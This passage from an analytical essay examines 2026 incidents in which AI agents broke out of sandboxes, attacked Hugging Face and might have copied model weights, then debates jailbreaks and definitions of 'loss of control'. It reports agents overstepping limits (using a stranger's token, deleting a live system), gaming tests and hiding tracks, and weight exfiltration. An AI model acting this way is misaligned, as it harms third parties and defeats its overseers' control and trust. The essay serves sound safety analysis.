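*On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, rejects the conclusion outright. It argues that the agents did not exfiltrate themselves and that someone could have walked up to OpenAI's computers and "pulled the plug". This is probably right, but OpenAI has not published the records needed to confirm it. Pulling the plug would also have stopped only the original, so the argument does not address the concern about a copy.

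### Who should have to prove it

Krueger wrote that a copy at large "doesn't seem all that likely", but he argued that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that there isn't one. He thought developers should have to do the same after every sandbox escape, however unlikely a copy seems. He compared AI companies with other safety-critical industries, which have to show failure rates of around one in a million.

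He is right that the developer should bear the burden, because only the developer has the logs, and an outsider has almost no way of finding a copy that sits unused on a disk. One reader replied to Krueger that anyone with enough specialised memory to run a large model would probably notice something using it all. That may be true of a copy running on a well-managed machine, but a stored copy uses none of that memory.

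People should still demand more proof that weights were not copied when copying is more likely. Claude Mythos Preview got around network restrictions so often during training that fully investigating each case would be impractical. After the incidents at Irregular, it would be enough to confirm that the test machines had no route to the weights. The intrusion into OpenAI's own network justifies much more, including having outsiders check the records for the weight files.

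Even that could not rule out a copy completely, since an intruder with enough access may be able to alter logs. A developer could meet Krueger's more modest request for "as much evidence as possible to convince independent experts". He also argued that companies unable to meet the one-in-a-million standard in general should not build these systems at all. That conclusion needs a separate argument about what the systems are worth and what else could go wrong with them.

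### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, a developer runs ten million tests of a capable agent. The agent leaves its sandbox in 100,000 of them. In 5,000 of those runs it then reaches the machines that hold the weights, and in 100 of the 5,000 it copies the weights out. In 20 other runs it copies them through access it already had, without leaving a sandbox.

| What the developer knows about a run | Runs that fit | Runs in which a copy left | Chance of a copy |
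|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10,000,000 | 120 | 0.0012% |
| The agent left its sandbox | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| It also reached the machines holding the weights | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| It reached them, but the logs show no large transfer | 4,905 | 5 | 0.1% |

The last row assumes that the logs reveal 95 of every 100 copies and never raise a false alarm.

Learning that an agent has escaped its sandbox should make a developer consider it more than 80 times as likely that the agent copied the model's weights out, so anyone who dismisses that possibility is ignoring evidence. The probability is still only 1 in 1,000. It is 20 times as high if the developer also knows that the agent reached the machines it would need to make the copy.

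Checking the logs, as Krueger wants, brings the chance back down by a factor of about 20, to 0.1%. That is a good practical reason to check them, but 0.1% is still a thousand times his figure of one in a million.

The result depends heavily on motive. Someone who thinks models are generally motivated to copy themselves might expect 1,000 of the escapes to end in a copy instead of 100, which would put the chance that any given escape ends in a copy at 1%. Much of the disagreement about whether to worry is probably about this chance, and tests of sandbox-breaking skill cannot settle it.

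### "The safeguards were off and it was told to hack, so nothing follows"

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport made a strong case that the Hugging Face attack showed carelessness by OpenAI and little else. OpenAI had connected a model without its usual guardrails to hacking tools, set it hacking problems and left it to work alone. Newport described getting around internet restrictions and breaking into servers as "exactly the kinds of things" such a system is for. He thought people outside cybersecurity had little to worry about. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* reports a milder version of this view from experts, who said the models were pursuing the goal humans had given them in ways nobody had anticipated.

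The argument depends on the assumptions that the safeguards were off, that the agents were following OpenAI's instructions, and that behaviour in such a test doesn't help predict behaviour elsewhere.

OpenAI did turn off the filters, but Wijk and colleagues understood that neither model was "helpful-only", meaning trained to comply with any request. GPT-5.6 Sol was the same model OpenAI offered to the public, except that its cyber filters were off.

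The claim about instructions is mostly wrong. OpenAI told each agent to exploit one particular flaw in one target, and said the agent would fail if it used another approach. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits, and Wijk and colleagues saw no case of an agent concluding that hacking it was an intended part of the task.

Agents also broke rules when nobody had asked them to hack anything, and these cases are hard to explain by the nature of a hacking test. The agent that first attacked OpenAI's package store, in May, was trying to complete a spreadsheet. According to OpenAI, another agent needed a protein database file a few days later and searched for it on Hugging Face using someone else's login token, which it had found exposed online.

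Fortune reports that METR could not confidently measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work by itself on coding tasks, because the model tried to cheat so often. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Newport also cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was using increasingly aggressive training methods and had been warned of a "breakaway hacking incident". He took this as further evidence of recklessness, which it is. But if people predicted the attack from how OpenAI trained its models, the attack is also evidence that they were right, and their prediction may apply to other models trained the same way.

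Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to the argument differently. He conceded that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had removed guardrails and might have botched the test environment, and that AI systems had been cheating on tests for years. He also accepted that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told. "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" he wrote.

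The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole world into paperclips, killing everyone. The AI follows its instruction exactly, with no wish to rebel. Alexander argued that training agents to succeed at tasks gives them goals of this kind. If he is right, Newport's point that a language model cannot develop malicious intent is not reassuring, because the danger does not depend on malice.

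Alexander wrote before OpenAI had published the agents' reasoning, so he could not say whether they knew they were doing wrong. He pointed to an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos came across an answer key. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words showed Mythos working out how to cover its tracks. The later finding that OpenAI's agents knew they were outside their task supports him.

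Newport's argument is still right about ordinary use, since OpenAI's production software and instructions can make such behaviour far rarer. The attack doesn't show whether the agents would have resisted being turned off, which was one of the questions Alexander thought most important. The independent investigation did not cover whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. In *Going rogue*, Häggström called the attack the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. The attack is good evidence that capable agents will break rules they understand to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that they would fight to stay in operation.

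### "It can be jailbroken, so it cannot be controlled"

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. But a developer that cannot make its model refuse a stranger's request may still be able to make it respect other limits.

This confuses what a model does for a user with what it does unprompted. Bengio and colleagues distinguish three conditions that must hold for people to lose control of an AI system: it must be able to undermine their control, have a tendency to do so, and be in an environment that gives it the opportunity. A jailbreak is mainly evidence about capability, because it shows what the model can do once it stops refusing. The user supplied the harmful aim, so the transcript contains little evidence about how the model would behave on an ordinary task.

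A model can also misbehave towards people who have not tried to trick it. The AI researcher Owain Evans described a version of GPT-4o that, after being retrained on insecure computer code, expressed admiration for a fictional AI that wiped out most of humanity. Futurism quotes Evans drawing an "important distinction" between this model and a jailbroken one. Testers who looked only for jailbreaks could miss a problem like this.

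The failures also have different remedies. A better filter makes jailbreaks harder but does not change the model's own tendencies. In Anthropic's Siren tests, the newest Claude models misused what they found outside their sandboxes far less often than earlier models. The product safeguards were off throughout, so they cannot explain the improvement.

Still, one kind of failure can be some evidence about another. Refusing harmful requests and staying within a task's limits both depend partly on training, which can fail in either case. A clever prompt can get a model to comply with a harmful request, and an impossible task can lead it to exceed the task's limits. A developer that is careless about one is probably more careless about the other.

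Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all developers are careless. Testers quickly jailbreak 80% of the careless developers' models and 40% of the careful ones'. Each year, 4% of careless developers and 1% of careful ones have a serious sandbox escape. A developer picked at random has a 2.5% chance of an escape each year. If testers quickly jailbreak that developer's model, the developer is twice as likely to be careless as careful, and the chance of an escape rises slightly, to 3%. This calculation assumes that carelessness is the only link between the two failures.

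A jailbreak could lead more directly to a sandbox escape if a user jailbroke an agent and told it to attack its own sandbox, but the sandbox would also have to fail. Uuk and colleagues point out that people may be able to control a model with the wrong aims if the safety measures around it are good enough. A jailbreak alone does not show that those measures have failed.

### The case for one broad term

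Some people would rather call all of these failures "loss of control" than argue about which boundary an AI crossed. The best reason is that several failures can have the same cause. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR says that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. If they have the same motives as the agents in July, they will keep looking for holes. Those motives could also lead an agent to attack a monitor or look for stored weights, so a company that treats each break-in as a separate fault may never fix their common cause.

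A broad term can also help people notice early warnings. OpenAI's responders might have stopped the hacking test in June if their instructions had told them to treat any unexpected coordination between agents as a possible loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking abilities that could come before a loss of control, including replication and resistance to shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out numbered warning levels, on the view that control is more likely to be lost gradually than all at once.

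Finally, a broad term is easy for the public to understand, and it covers cases that the narrower ones miss. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient fix, which caused a 13-hour outage. There was no jailbreak, escape or copied model, but the people in charge would reasonably have felt they had lost control.

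### The case against it

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems, and regaining control would be impossible or "extremely costly". There is no public evidence that any incident of 2026 qualified. The definition also excludes most of what people mean by jailbreaking and weight theft, because in those cases the user or the thief, rather than the developer, controls the model.

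Other definitions are far wider. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes a US Senate bill whose definition includes any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". That could cover an agent that edits the wrong file. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that writers on the subject often don't explain what control is or what it means to have it.

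A wide definition of "loss of control" can cause false alarms. Stix and colleagues warn that "crying wolf" over events that fall short of a real loss of control could make people sceptical of the danger. If the definition is too narrow, people may be falsely reassured, because a developer could truthfully report no loss of control after its agents had spent days inside someone else's servers. Either definition can also lead a company to spend its "loss of control" budget on the wrong defence.

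Part of the disagreement is about what the term is for. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrow definition because catastrophes need a different kind of emergency response from lesser incidents. People looking for early warnings need a wider definition, because it may be too late to act once an event meets the narrow one.

Stix and colleagues suggest a compromise: keep the broad term "loss of control" but divide it into degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The Hugging Face attack would probably be a deviation, given the damage known so far.

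The degree of a loss of control helps officials decide how urgently to respond, but engineers also need to know which boundary failed. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI would be far more useful if the state published the degree and the failed boundary for each one.
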